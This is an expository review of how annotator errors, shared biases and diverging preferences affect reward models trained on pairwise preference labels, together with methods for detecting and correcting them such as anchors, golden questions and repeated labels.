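On some questions, most people choose the wrong answer. In the Linda problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983, people read about an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which cannot be more probable than the first. As Horter and colleagues point out, preferences collected on such questions would train a reward model to make the same error. Adding annotators from the same population would only make the wrong label look more certain.

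It is less clear how often annotators share errors in ordinary preference data. Much of the evidence concerns style. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where users compare two anonymous chatbots. They estimated the effects of formatting, length and language together, controlling for which models wrote the answers. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning. The odds were 8% higher for the same difference in length and 17% higher for a more varied vocabulary.

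These effects are small. Raising the odds by 11% moves an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%. On the log-odds scale, that is a shift of 0.10, compared with 3.93 for the polished pairs in the example. A shift of 0.10 can reverse only pairs that are already nearly even. But pairs may be nearly even because annotators miss a large difference in quality, and there a shift of 0.10 against the better answer lowers accuracy to 47.5%. A single label is then hard to tell from a guess, but the majority of a large enough group would still choose the wrong answer.

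A preference for longer answers is not necessarily a mistake. Zilinskas and his coauthors caution that a longer answer may be more complete. Length matters more on some sites than others. *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers about scientific literature, reports a coefficient of 0.141 for length, compared with 0.25 on Chatbot Arena and 0.33 on Search Arena, where the chatbots can search the web.

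Citations are better evidence of shared errors, because readers can check whether a source supports a claim. *Search Arena* (2025) found that irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. These coefficients imply that voters would tend to choose an answer with three irrelevant citations over an otherwise equal one with two supporting citations.

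Other voters seem to check more carefully, so the same kind of error can apparently be common in one group of annotators and rare in another. *SciArena* found a clear preference for relevant, correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people comparing answers to research questions preferred fewer but more diverse citations, and penalized answers whose inline citations didn't match the reference list. Longer answers still had a large advantage, with an estimated effect of 21.4% on win rate.

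In two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and trusted the model behind them more. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Questions about such conflicts have no answer key, so whether the ratings are errors depends on what the participants would prefer on reflection.

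Confident wording may also mislead annotators. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people depend too much on overconfident models. This is indirect evidence about preference labels, because relying on an answer is different from choosing it over another.

Studies that compare people's judgments with checkable answers mostly find accuracy well above 50%. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people expressed a preference on 57 of 96 comparisons, and 41 of those preferences (72%) matched a language model's scores for correctness. The 95% interval is 59% to 82%, and the scores may contain errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who reviewed an AI's annotations of emissions tables were right 66% of the time, or 68% if they had to correct whatever they marked as wrong. People who viewed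 AI more favorably left more of its errors uncorrected, so their mistakes tended in one direction.

Those averages are low, but not below 50%. They are close to the 70% in the example, and an average alone can't show whether the errors are spread evenly or concentrated on a fifth of the items. Distinguishing these cases requires several judgments on each of many pairs with known answers.

Reward models' biases don't come only from annotators' errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models with people on answers altered to be longer, vaguer or more flattering, or to have more jargon or structure. The reward models' preferences for the altered answers differed from people's by more than 50% for vagueness and jargon, but only about 15% for structure. People reading the pairs would therefore often have disagreed with the reward model, at least about vague answers.

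### Close pairs and hidden differences

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, examines what comparisons can reveal when annotators have limited attention. Xing defines the true reward as the one an annotator would apply after considering everything relevant, and distinguishes two reasons why labels might split evenly. The answers may be almost equally good, or one may be much worse in a way that is hard to notice, such as a subtle error in a fluent argument. The Bradley-Terry model assigns both cases a small reward gap.

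In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing A over B are

ℓ = η + β · (R_A − R_B), with β ≥ 0

Here R is the true reward and β measures how much attention the annotator pays to the difference. The default, η, is a pull that has nothing to do with the reward, such as a liking for longer answers. With enough labels on a pair we can learn ℓ, but not the terms that make it up. Xing proves that for any rewards at all, and any attention levels, some set of defaults reproduces the data exactly:

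η = ℓ − β · (R_A − R_B)

On the polished pairs of the example, the log-odds of choosing the correct answer are −2.20. At least three stories fit.

| Explanation | Reward of correct answer minus polished mistake | β | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| The polished answer really is better | −2.20 | 1 | 0 |
| Annotators notice correctness, but polish outweighs it | 1.73 | 1 | −3.93 |
| Annotators don't check the facts at all | 1.73 | 0 | −2.20 |

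Better priors, larger networks and more labels of the same kind do not eliminate any of the three unless they restrict β or η.

Setting every default to zero restores the direction, because β can't be negative and the majority on each pair then never favors the worse answer. This assumes that annotators do no worse than chance on any pair. More labels then help, but Xing shows that the number needed to tell which answer is better grows with 1/β² when attention is low, so halving attention requires about four times as many labels. If β is zero, no number of labels is enough.

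A Bradley-Terry fit can rank answers wrongly even when the majority is right on every pair. Xing's example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. In one version, A wins 60% of labels against B and 60% against C, while B wins 88% against C because the difference between B and C is much easier to see. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the fitted rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks first although most annotators prefer A to B. Accuracy above 50% on a pair makes a large enough majority vote correct on that pair, but a single set of scores needs a more regular pattern of errors to rank the answers correctly.

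This second problem affects the log-odds around loops of comparisons, such as A to B to C and back to A, which add up to zero if one reward explains all the labels. In 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes between 32 chatbots, Xing found that 4.2% of the variation could not be explained by any set of scores, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The result weakens to p = 0.06 when ties count as half a win for each side. Xing notes that pooling votes from different people and prompts could produce the same pattern without any lapse of attention.

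The loop test cannot detect the errors in the running example. A consistent preference for polish acts like extra reward, so scores of 1.73, 0 and 3.93 satisfy the condition.

### Letting reliability vary by pair

Analysts can model reliability pair by pair instead of assuming that it is constant, but they have to specify in advance what reliability depends on.

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) give each pair of chatbots a multiplier on the difference between their scores. A separate multiplier for every pair would be unidentifiable, so they make it depend on how the two chatbots are related or how similar their answers are. They fix the multiplier at 1 for unrelated chatbots. On 1.8 million Arena votes, they estimate a multiplier of 1.37 for two versions of the same model and 1.26 for two sizes of one generation. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted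 70% win rate to 76%.

This is the opposite of what we would expect if voters had limited attention, which should make near-copies harder to tell apart. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that similar answers differ in only a few details, so voters compare those details directly. Their correction roughly halves the error in the predicted odds between related models but barely changes the leaderboard. They caution that the result concerns chatbots averaged over many prompts and may not carry over to reward models. Their multipliers are always positive, so they can strengthen or weaken a preference but never reverse it.

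Horter and colleagues vary reliability by label. A language model acting as judge estimates the probability D that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the label gets a reliability of

β = σ( k · (θ − D) )

where θ sets the level of suspicion at which a label starts to lose influence and k sets how quickly it does so. This β lies between 0 and 1, so a suspect label can lose its influence but not change direction. The correct direction has to come from the annotators who resisted the bias. If they are outnumbered three to one, the fit favors the sound answer only when their labels get more than three times the β of the others.

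In the simulation, with three biased labels for every sound one, the trained model chose the sound answer 67.6% of the time, against 1.8% with a fixed β. Much of this gain depended on the judge's accuracy. The gain exceeded 80 percentage points for 21 types of bias that the judge recognized with over 85% accuracy, but was at most one point for four types on which it was close to guessing. The judge also systematically chose the wrong answer on some biases, which the researchers corrected using 20 labeled examples of each type. They compared the method with fixed and random values of β, but not with training directly on the judge's choices, which would show how much the simulated human labels add.

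Response times might help to estimate attention. Xing analyzed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, a task with known answers. Average response times fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences, so they provide some information about how much two options differ, which a single label doesn't. But they can't be used to tell which option is better, because someone quickly fooled by a polished mistake looks much like someone who quickly spots the right answer.

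An analyst could also model the default itself by adding a term for polish to the reward model, estimating it with the other terms, and leaving it out when scoring answers. In the example this works perfectly, putting correct answers 1.73 above both kinds of mistake. But the model fits the labels exactly as well as one that treats polish as a virtue. Leaving the term out is a judgment that polish has no value, which the labels can't support or refute. When Zilinskas and colleagues made this kind of adjustment for style in a ranking of 116 chatbots, 36 moved by at least ten places. Comparisons with outside benchmarks gave no sign that the adjusted ranking measured ability better, so the researchers recommend publishing both rankings.

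Methods that discard outliers, such as SelectiveRM from Pan and colleagues, have the same weakness on the polished pairs as on a dataset where most labels are reversed. Nine out of ten labels on the polished pairs are wrong, so the outliers these methods discard are the correct labels.

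## Annotators who want different things

An annotator who keeps contradicting the fitted rewards may be making errors, or may want something different from the other annotators. Anonymous labels don't distinguish these cases. Knowing who gave each label shows whether the same people always dissent, but not whether they are mistaken.

### Two readings of the same labels

Suppose 70% of annotators hold a reward r, the other 30% hold −r, and everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model. If Δ is the reward gap under r, a label from a randomly chosen annotator favors A with probability

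P = 0.7 · σ(Δ) + 0.3 · σ(−Δ)

This is also the formula for one shared reward with a flip rate of 30%. The two cases match for every Δ, so we cannot distinguish them from anonymous labels, however many labels or pairs we collect. Yet if the true label is the choice each annotator meant to record, J is 1 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

The table adds two more explanations that fit equally well. It uses a reward gap of 1 and shows what would happen if some annotators labeled the same pair twice.

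| Explanation | Labels for A | Two people agree | One person gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone holds r, and 30% of labels flip at random | 59.2% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| 40% hold r, and 60% guess | 59.2% | 51.7% | 54.3% |
| 70% hold r, and 30% hold −r | 59.2% | 51.7% | 60.7% |
| Everyone holds r, but 30% misread the instructions and mark the worse response | 59.2% | 51.7% | 60.7% |

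Repeated labels separate the first three rows, but the last two are identical in every column.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a more general result that doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model. They define persistent disagreement, τ, as the variance between people in their average answer to a question, with answers coded as +1 and −1. It satisfies

disagreement between two people − disagreement of one person with themselves = τ / 2

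In the third row, the difference is 9 percentage points, so τ is 0.18. Anonymous labels alone can't determine τ unless everyone gives the same answer. They also can't show how many people had no preference and picked a response only because the form required one. To learn that, developers have to let annotators decline to choose.

An evenly split pair could therefore mean that everyone is torn, that half the annotators always choose A and half always choose B, or that nobody cares. These cases call for different actions, such as averaging out the noise, personalizing the model or asking a better question. In simulations, a rule for choosing between these three actions performed near chance with 512 anonymous labels per pair. It became reliable only when it also had repeated labels and labels from people who were free to abstain. But Saravanan and colleagues caution that persistent disagreement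 may come from different values or from something less meaningful, such as different readings of the grading criteria.

If developers know who gave each label, they can distinguish the 30% group from random flips without showing anyone the same pair twice. On pairs with a reward gap of 1, a member of the group would agree with r only 27% of the time, whereas under random flips everyone would agree with it 59% of the time. Once the rewards are known, about fifty labels per person would usually be enough to tell which is happening. Developers still couldn't tell from those labels whether a person who agrees with r 27% of the time wants something different or has misread the instructions.

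### Correcting people who are not wrong

A signed-trust method such as TriTrust-PBRL would give the 30% group a trust of −1 and train on their labels in reverse. This recovers useful data if they misread the instructions, but if they want the opposite of the majority, it counts each of their choices as a vote for the response they rejected.

With plenty of labels from both groups on every pair, reversing the minority's labels gives the same rewards as leaving them out. Reversal does more damage where the majority hasn't labeled anything. If only minority members label the prompts on some topic, and 73% of their labels favor B, the fitted model would give A a reward 1 higher than B's. In PRISM, every conversation has a single participant, so reversing an annotator's labels would produce rewards that contradict their preferences on conversations no one else has seen.

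Few real groups disagree with the majority about everything. A group that agrees with the majority on 80% of pairs and opposes it on the other 20% would get positive trust, so the method wouldn't reverse its labels. But the method would still treat the dissent as noise, and the majority would outvote the group on the pairs where they differ.

Some methods treat disagreement among annotators as error. RE-PO lowers the reliability of annotators whose labels consistently conflict with the preferences the model has learned so far, which Cao and colleagues describe as downweighting noisy annotators. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) presents a training method for image generators that is designed to "identify and suppress problematic minority samples". Neither description accounts for annotators who accurately report a different preference.

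### The counterpart of a disease status

A patient either has a disease or doesn't, whatever the tests show, and doctors can sometimes check with a better test. Some preference questions also have a right answer, whatever the annotators say. If two responses add the same numbers and only one gets the correct total, an annotator who prefers the other for its accuracy has made an error.

For matters of taste, the closest thing to a true label is one person's settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues list four marks of a genuine preference: it stays the same over time, stays the same when the question is reworded, predicts what the person chooses, and fits with their related attitudes. Such a preference exists apart from any single label, so a label can be wrong about it. But one person's preference doesn't make a response better for everybody.

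In the medical model, the hidden class is a property of the patient, and every test is meant to detect it. With opposed groups, the hidden class is a property of the annotator, which changes what label switching means. If all annotators share one reward, global reversal gives a different account of the same data, in which 70% of the labels are wrong instead of 30%. If there are two groups, it only changes the notation. If we write r′ for −r, "70% hold r and 30% hold −r" becomes "30% hold r′ and 70% hold −r′", which describes the same people, so we no longer need the better-than-chance assumption to choose between the two descriptions.

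Developers still have to decide whom to serve. The table shows the trained policy's chance of giving response A under different rules. It assumes a reward gap of 1, a τ of 1 in the policy's KL penalty, and a π_ref that gives A and B equally often.

| Rule | Chance of A |
|---|---|
| Follow the majority's reward | 73% |
| Average everyone's rewards | 60% |
| Make the worse-off group's loss as small as possible | 50% |
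| Train a policy for each group | 73% for the majority, 27% for the minority |

All four rules use the same estimates, so improving the estimates won't settle which rule to use. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) argues for the average. Each group's rewards are known only up to an added constant, and the paper shows that a rule for combining rewards must be a weighted sum to give a ranking that doesn't depend on those constants. This excludes maximizing the lowest reward but not the third rule in the table, because a loss is a difference between two rewards and the constant cancels. Averaging also has a problem, because it assumes that a gap of 1 means the same to both groups, and we can't tell from labels whether a group has stronger preferences or just chooses more consistently. Shirali and colleagues accept that policymakers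 might want to give disadvantaged people more weight, and call the choice "inherently a social and policy question".

### Crowd-PrefRL

Chhan and colleagues designed Crowd-PrefRL to train simulated robots on the preferences of a crowd. Every user labels every pair of short behavior clips. The spectral method combines the weighted votes into one label per pair, and an ordinary reward model learns from those labels.

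The first experiments used crowds that shared one goal. Simulated users differed in how consistently they chose, how much they favored the end of a clip, and how often they made mistakes. Most had error rates between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% that an earlier study found in people. Chhan and colleagues generated 100 crowds of each size (7, 11 and 15 users) for a walking task. Spectral labels were more accurate than a majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by up to four percentage points, and nearly always more accurate than the best single user. The advantage grew as the users' error rates varied more, and didn't depend much on crowd size.

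They then trained robots on three tasks with two crowds of 15. For the first crowd, the spectral labels were expected to be about four points more accurate than a majority vote, and the robots trained on them scored higher on all three tasks. On two tasks, their scores came close to those of robots trained on error-free labels. For the second crowd, the two kinds of label were about equally accurate and the robots' scores were closer together. Each score is the average of the middle six of ten runs, so the scores understate how much the results varied.

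In another experiment, 11 of 15 users judging a one-legged hopping robot preferred clips in which it moved forward faster, while a minority of four preferred clips in which it jumped higher. Chhan and colleagues trained the robot on the average of the two goals, paused training after 25,000 and 100,000 steps, and had the crowd label 100 pairs of clips each time.

After 25,000 steps, the weights separated the crowd's two groups at about zero. The robot had not yet learned to combine forward movement with height, so clips with more forward movement tended to have slightly less height. After 100,000 steps it had learned to combine them, and clips that were better for one goal were usually better for the other. The two groups then chose the same clips, and their weights no longer differed.

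A crowd of 150, with 110 users in the majority and 40 in the minority, gave the same result. A clustering method that sets the number of groups automatically found two groups after 25,000 steps and one after 100,000. Chhan and colleagues took the two groups found at 25,000 steps and combined the labels within each separately. Measured against each group's own goal, the combined labels had an error rate of about 1% for the minority and 0% for the majority.

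Without that separation, the method works against the minority. It multiplies each vote by the user's weight, so if a user with a negative weight votes for the higher jump, the vote adds to the total for the other clip. Parisi and colleagues showed that the spectral method could detect a "cartel", meaning a small group trying to steer the result away from the truth. Chhan and colleagues use the same calculation but redefine a cartel as a minority that consistently gives different feedback, for example because it has different goals.

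The four users' weights also changed, even though their goals stayed the same. A weight describes how a person's choices relate to other people's on a particular set of pairs, so it isn't a fixed measure of that person's reliability. If a dataset has few pairs where two goals conflict, the minority's choices will look like everyone else's, and the labels will contain little information about what to do in those conflicts.

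All of these users were simulated, and the method needs a label from every user on every pair, which no large preference dataset has.

### Learning several rewards

Fitting a single reward to groups with opposed preferences can please neither. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one annotator likes iced coffee, another likes hot coffee, and the data don't record who gave each label. A model trained on the pooled labels favors lukewarm coffee. Similarly, a language model trained on labels from two simulated annotators, one who liked short sentences and one who liked long ones, learned to write medium-length sentences. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who gave each label, but the same approach failed on the language model.

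*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) explains that if half the population has reward function r and the other half has −r, the labels for every pair split 50–50 whatever r is, exactly as they would if annotators were guessing. Adding annotators doesn't help if each gives only one label.

Asking people to choose the best of three responses helps. Suppose half of the population assigns A, B and C rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the other half assigns the opposite. A and C are each chosen 38% of the time and B only 24%, whereas people who guessed would choose each a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from econometrics showing that such choices can identify the whole distribution of preferences. The theorem requires that rewards be weighted sums of known features, that those features vary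 enough, and that what people want be unrelated to which responses they see. Three-way choices still can't distinguish someone who misreads the instruction and picks the worst response from someone with the opposite reward.

Many binary labels from each person would also be enough, but the number needed grows with the number of features in the reward model, which may have thousands.

Their training method, EM-DPO, learns a separate policy for each group:

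1. Start with several copies of the language model, one for each assumed group.
2. Calculate the probability that each annotator belongs to each group, from how well that group's model predicts their choices.
3. Train each model on everyone's labels, weighted by those probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested it on three simulated personalities, the first two of which were exact opposites. Each user gave one label. For each personality, the table shows how often the best of the trained models predicted that personality's preferences.

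| Training method | First (30% of users) | Its opposite (30%) | Third (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Separate DPO with known groups | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Ordinary DPO learned the third personality's preferences and almost nothing about the other two, whose labels cancelled out. Three-way choices helped both opposed groups by only a few points, and knowing the groups in advance helped far more. In a second test, users simulated from opinion polls in four countries each answered 32 questions. EM-DPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO for two countries and less accurate for the other two.

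*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives each response a distribution of rewards instead of a single score, in order to detect "hidden context". This is anything that affects the labels but is missing from the training data, including different tastes, irrational choices and inconsistent grading criteria. A wide distribution can be a sign of hidden context, but doesn't show which kind. In experiments with chatbots, the method also made the models significantly less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

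### When there may be no preference to recover

Both approaches assume that annotators have preferences to learn, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they often don't. They draw on sixty years of survey research to distinguish genuine preferences from non-attitudes, which people make up because they have to answer, and from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A fourth category, measurement artifacts, covers failures of the task, such as confusing instructions.

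When annotators scored very similar material more than once on a 100-point scale, their scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. One PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. One PluriHarms participant saw two versions of a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and rated the harm of one at 100 and the other at 0.

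Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 of the PRISM cases, in which the prompt and response were identical, and found 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artifacts and one genuine but unsettled preference. They selected these cases because they were inconsistent, so the proportions don't apply to PRISM as a whole. A 15-point change also doesn't necessarily reverse a choice between two responses.

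In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence against treating inconsistency as random noise. Part of the difference could be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, filtering by consistency would also remove people with more permissive views.

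Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should treat these categories differently, by discarding or downweighting non-attitudes, fixing faulty tasks, and keeping genuine minority preferences. This is their reply to the objection that richer noise models, with extra parameters for each annotator and each question, could account for all the categories. Developers can't tell from any single noise parameter which treatment to use. The paper is less strict about constructed preferences, and agrees that if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, training on this as a weak preference can be reasonable.

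Another reply is that a consensus label can be a useful summary even if no hidden preference lies behind it. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) treats comparison data as a record of how often people prefer one response to another, whether or not the Bradley-Terry model holds. If the true label is simply the response that most labels would favor, the assumption that labels are at least as good as chance on every pair holds by definition. But it then gives no reason to think that annotators who disagree with the majority are wrong.

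When a reward model extends the summary to more than two responses, its ranking depends on which alternatives the developers included. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the alternatives. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 1,519 opinion-poll questions and found that changing how often each alternative appeared could change the Borda ranking for 306 of them, and the winner for 136. They regard a policy trained on pooled preferences as a tool for making decisions, and advise against using it to represent what a population wants.

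## Outside information that settles the direction

A preference label records behavior, and behavior alone can't show whether people are choosing what they want or its opposite. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general result for any agent whose rationality is unknown.

Suppose we describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function, and p is the planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Even an observer who knows π perfectly can't work back to R, because any reward gives π when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π. Whatever the observer then does on the person's behalf, the loss under some compatible reward is at least half of the largest possible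 loss.

A natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates the pair, and find that some of the simplest pairs are absurd. Applied to an annotator, three of them would be:

- The annotator wants nothing and marks responses by a fixed rule.
- The annotator wants to give exactly the labels they gave, slips included.
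- The annotator wants to avoid giving exactly those labels, and fails every time.

A believable account of someone's biases probably requires a longer program. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step informally and state it as a conjecture.

Favoring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish a plausible planner-reward pair (p, R) from its opposite. Let the reversed planner −p be defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the pair (−p, −R) explains the behavior equally well. Its program is about as long, because it needs little more than two extra minus signs. Global reversal in a reward model is a special case of this.

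Two programs that are "about as long" as each other can still differ greatly in probability. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so a ten-bit difference would mean odds of about 1,000 to 1. But we can't tell from the argument which program is shorter. In a reward model with signed trust, reversing the signs of the last layer's weights and the trusts adds no length.

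Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Observation can't supply these assumptions, but people evidently share some of them, since they often agree about when somebody else is acting irrationally.

### What a restricted noise model rules out

The theorem allows every conceivable planner, but preference models allow only a few. The table shows how the ambiguity shrinks as the model becomes stricter, assuming unlimited labels and enough overlap between annotators.

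| Ways of choosing that the model allows | Rewards that fit the labels |
|---|---|
| Any | All of them |
| A separate J for each pair, positive or negative | Either order on each unconnected pair |
| One signed trust per annotator | One reward and its reverse, apart from level and scale |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | One reward, apart from its level |

By the third row, most of the ambiguity the theorem describes is gone, but the reversed reward remains because a model that allows a trust of α also allows −α. A restriction rules out the reversed reward only if it allows some planner but not its negative. The Bradley-Terry model does this by fixing α at 1.

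*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that a stricter model of an agent also lets an observer learn more about its preferences. If the observer assumes only that the agent is a no-regret learner, which in the long run does about as well as the best fixed strategy, the observer can learn the agent's preferred action in each state but nothing general about the rest of its preferences. If the agent instead chooses with Boltzmann probabilities, as in Bradley-Terry, the paper bounds the error in the estimated rewards. Both assumptions imply that the agent tends towards what it wants, so neither result tests the direction.

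Economists face the same problem when they infer people's goals and beliefs from their decisions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that this inference requires strong prior assumptions that are hard to verify, but that models with roughly correct assumptions can accurately predict behavior under new conditions. Such predictions support a direction only if the new condition has a known value to people, as a payment does, because otherwise the reversed pair predicts the same behavior.

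Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example in which one extra fact would help identify a player's goal. Alice has a full house, and only four tens would beat her. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that his hand is stronger. The two goals are opposites, but both explain the call. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would show which goal she has, because she could no longer be mistaken about who would win.

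### How few anchors the direction needs

An anchor comparison, a pair whose correct order developers know from outside the preference data, serves the same purpose for preference labels. If global reversal is the only remaining ambiguity, developers only have to decide once, for the whole dataset, whether to reverse the fitted rewards. They can reverse them if the labels agree with fewer than half of the anchors.

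Suppose the labels are 70% accurate and there are 15 independent anchors with one label each. There is a 5% chance that the labels agree with seven or fewer anchors and so point in the wrong direction. The table gives the number of anchors needed to keep this risk at about 5% or less.

| Accuracy of the labels | J | Anchors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 3 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 7 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 15 |
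| 60% | 0.2 | About 65 |
| 55% | 0.1 | About 270 |

The number of anchors needed grows roughly as 1/J² and doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. By comparison, the three-response formula needed about 7,500 labels for a rough estimate of J's size, without its sign. Starting from a majority vote requires no anchors, but it assumes the direction that the anchors would test.

The count also shows how strong the evidence is. If the labels must be either 70% or 30% accurate, agreement on 10 of 15 anchors favors 70% by (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. Agreement on eight favors it by only 2.3 to 1, so a careful developer would collect more anchors.

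These figures hold only if the anchors are independent. If annotators share a misunderstanding of one kind of arithmetic problem, 15 versions of that problem are little better than a single anchor.

### Checking each kind of pair

Anchors can settle the overall direction correctly and still leave whole groups of pairs reversed. In the earlier example of shared errors, annotators were right on 85% of pairs with a plain mistake but only 10% of pairs with a polished one, which averages to 70% across the dataset. Fifteen anchors drawn at random from that dataset would include three polished pairs on average, and none 3.5% of the time. The anchors would usually show, correctly, that the labels are better than chance overall, but the reward model would still prefer polished mistakes.

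The choice of anchors matters even for the overall direction. If all 15 came from the polished pairs, the labels would almost certainly disagree with most of them. Developers would then flip every label in the dataset and reduce its accuracy from 70% to 30%.

The more common problem is probably that anchors overstate accuracy on hard pairs, because the pairs whose order developers can be sure of tend to be easy. Anchors drawn only from the plain mistakes would give an estimated label accuracy of 85%.

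Certifying a kind of pair also takes more anchors than choosing between two opposite explanations, because the accuracy could be anything, including 50%. If annotators are 70% accurate on some kind of pair, developers need about 37 anchors of that kind for an 80% chance of showing that accuracy exceeds one half, using a standard 5% test. Estimating the accuracy to within five percentage points takes about 320 anchors, or about 3,200 for ten kinds of pair. Developers also have to know which kinds to check.

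### Hidden test questions

Companies that hire annotators often mix in questions whose answers they already know. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of these test questions should be about the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. That would be 14 questions per person for MultiPref's annotators, with about 184 labels each, and four for PRISM's median participant, with 19 comparisons. On four questions, someone with 70% accuracy would get two or fewer right 35% of the time. Reusing a small set of questions saves money, but workers can learn to recognize them and warn each other.

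Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study how to choose golden questions when annotators respond to incentives. They argue that the answers should be certain, and that the questions should look like the ordinary ones so that annotators can't work harder only on the test. They also prove that adding questions helps less than one would expect from standard statistics, because annotators who know that a bonus depends on passing will reduce their effort until they are only just likely to pass. In an optimal bonus scheme, the variance in who gets the bonus falls as 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions, whereas it would fall exponentially if effort were fixed. Going from 100 questions to 10,000 reduces it only about fourteenfold.

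In their experiment, 90 people each chose the safer response in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were test questions that determined a bonus. Half the participants saw these two as ordinary-looking pairs, and the other half saw the same pairs with an instruction to pick a particular response. The table shows accuracy on the other seven pairs.

| Type of test question | Passed both | Failed at least one |
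|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that ordinary-looking questions identify good annotators better. The evidence is weak, because the two gaps differ by only four points, with a standard error of at least five. The result suggests that labels on this task are right more often than wrong, since even the people who failed were right about 80% of the time. But the seven pairs were easy, chosen because a reward model assigned high confidence to the dataset's label.

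The researchers chose the test questions in a similar way, by taking the pairs on which a reward model was most certain. Using these questions to settle the direction is circular, because a reward model trained on reversed labels would be just as certain of the wrong answers, and honest annotators would fail the test. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that human experts should filter the candidates. A reader can check the direction of the questions they used without the model. In one, the prompt asked how to make a former partner feel bad on social media. One response explained how and the other advised against it, which is clearly safer.

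### Repeated questions and expert review

Another way to monitor annotators is to show them some pairs twice. In *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), annotators treat a share η of pairs carefully and guess on the rest. Their two answers to a pair agree with probability

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ allows for careful people changing their minds. If an expert labels the pair instead, the annotator and the expert agree with probability

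(1 + c̄η)/2

where c̄ is close to 1 if both have clear preferences in the same direction, near 0 if most pairs are close, and negative if their preferences are opposed.

Suppose every pair has a reward gap of 1, and the expert and careful annotators all follow the Bradley-Terry model. The expert would agree with a fully careful annotator on 60.7% of pairs, and with an annotator who guesses a fifth of the time on 58.5%. Telling these two annotators apart with a 5% error rate in either direction would take about 5,700 expert labels. It would take fewer than 60 with repeated questions and a δ of 0.02, the value Liu, Wang and colleagues use in their main calculations.

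That advantage depends heavily on δ. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten people who repeated their choices after three days gave the same answer 68% of the time. If they were all fully careful, δ was 0.64, and the test would need about 1,900 repeated pairs. A shorter delay would make the answers more consistent, but partly because people would remember their earlier ones.

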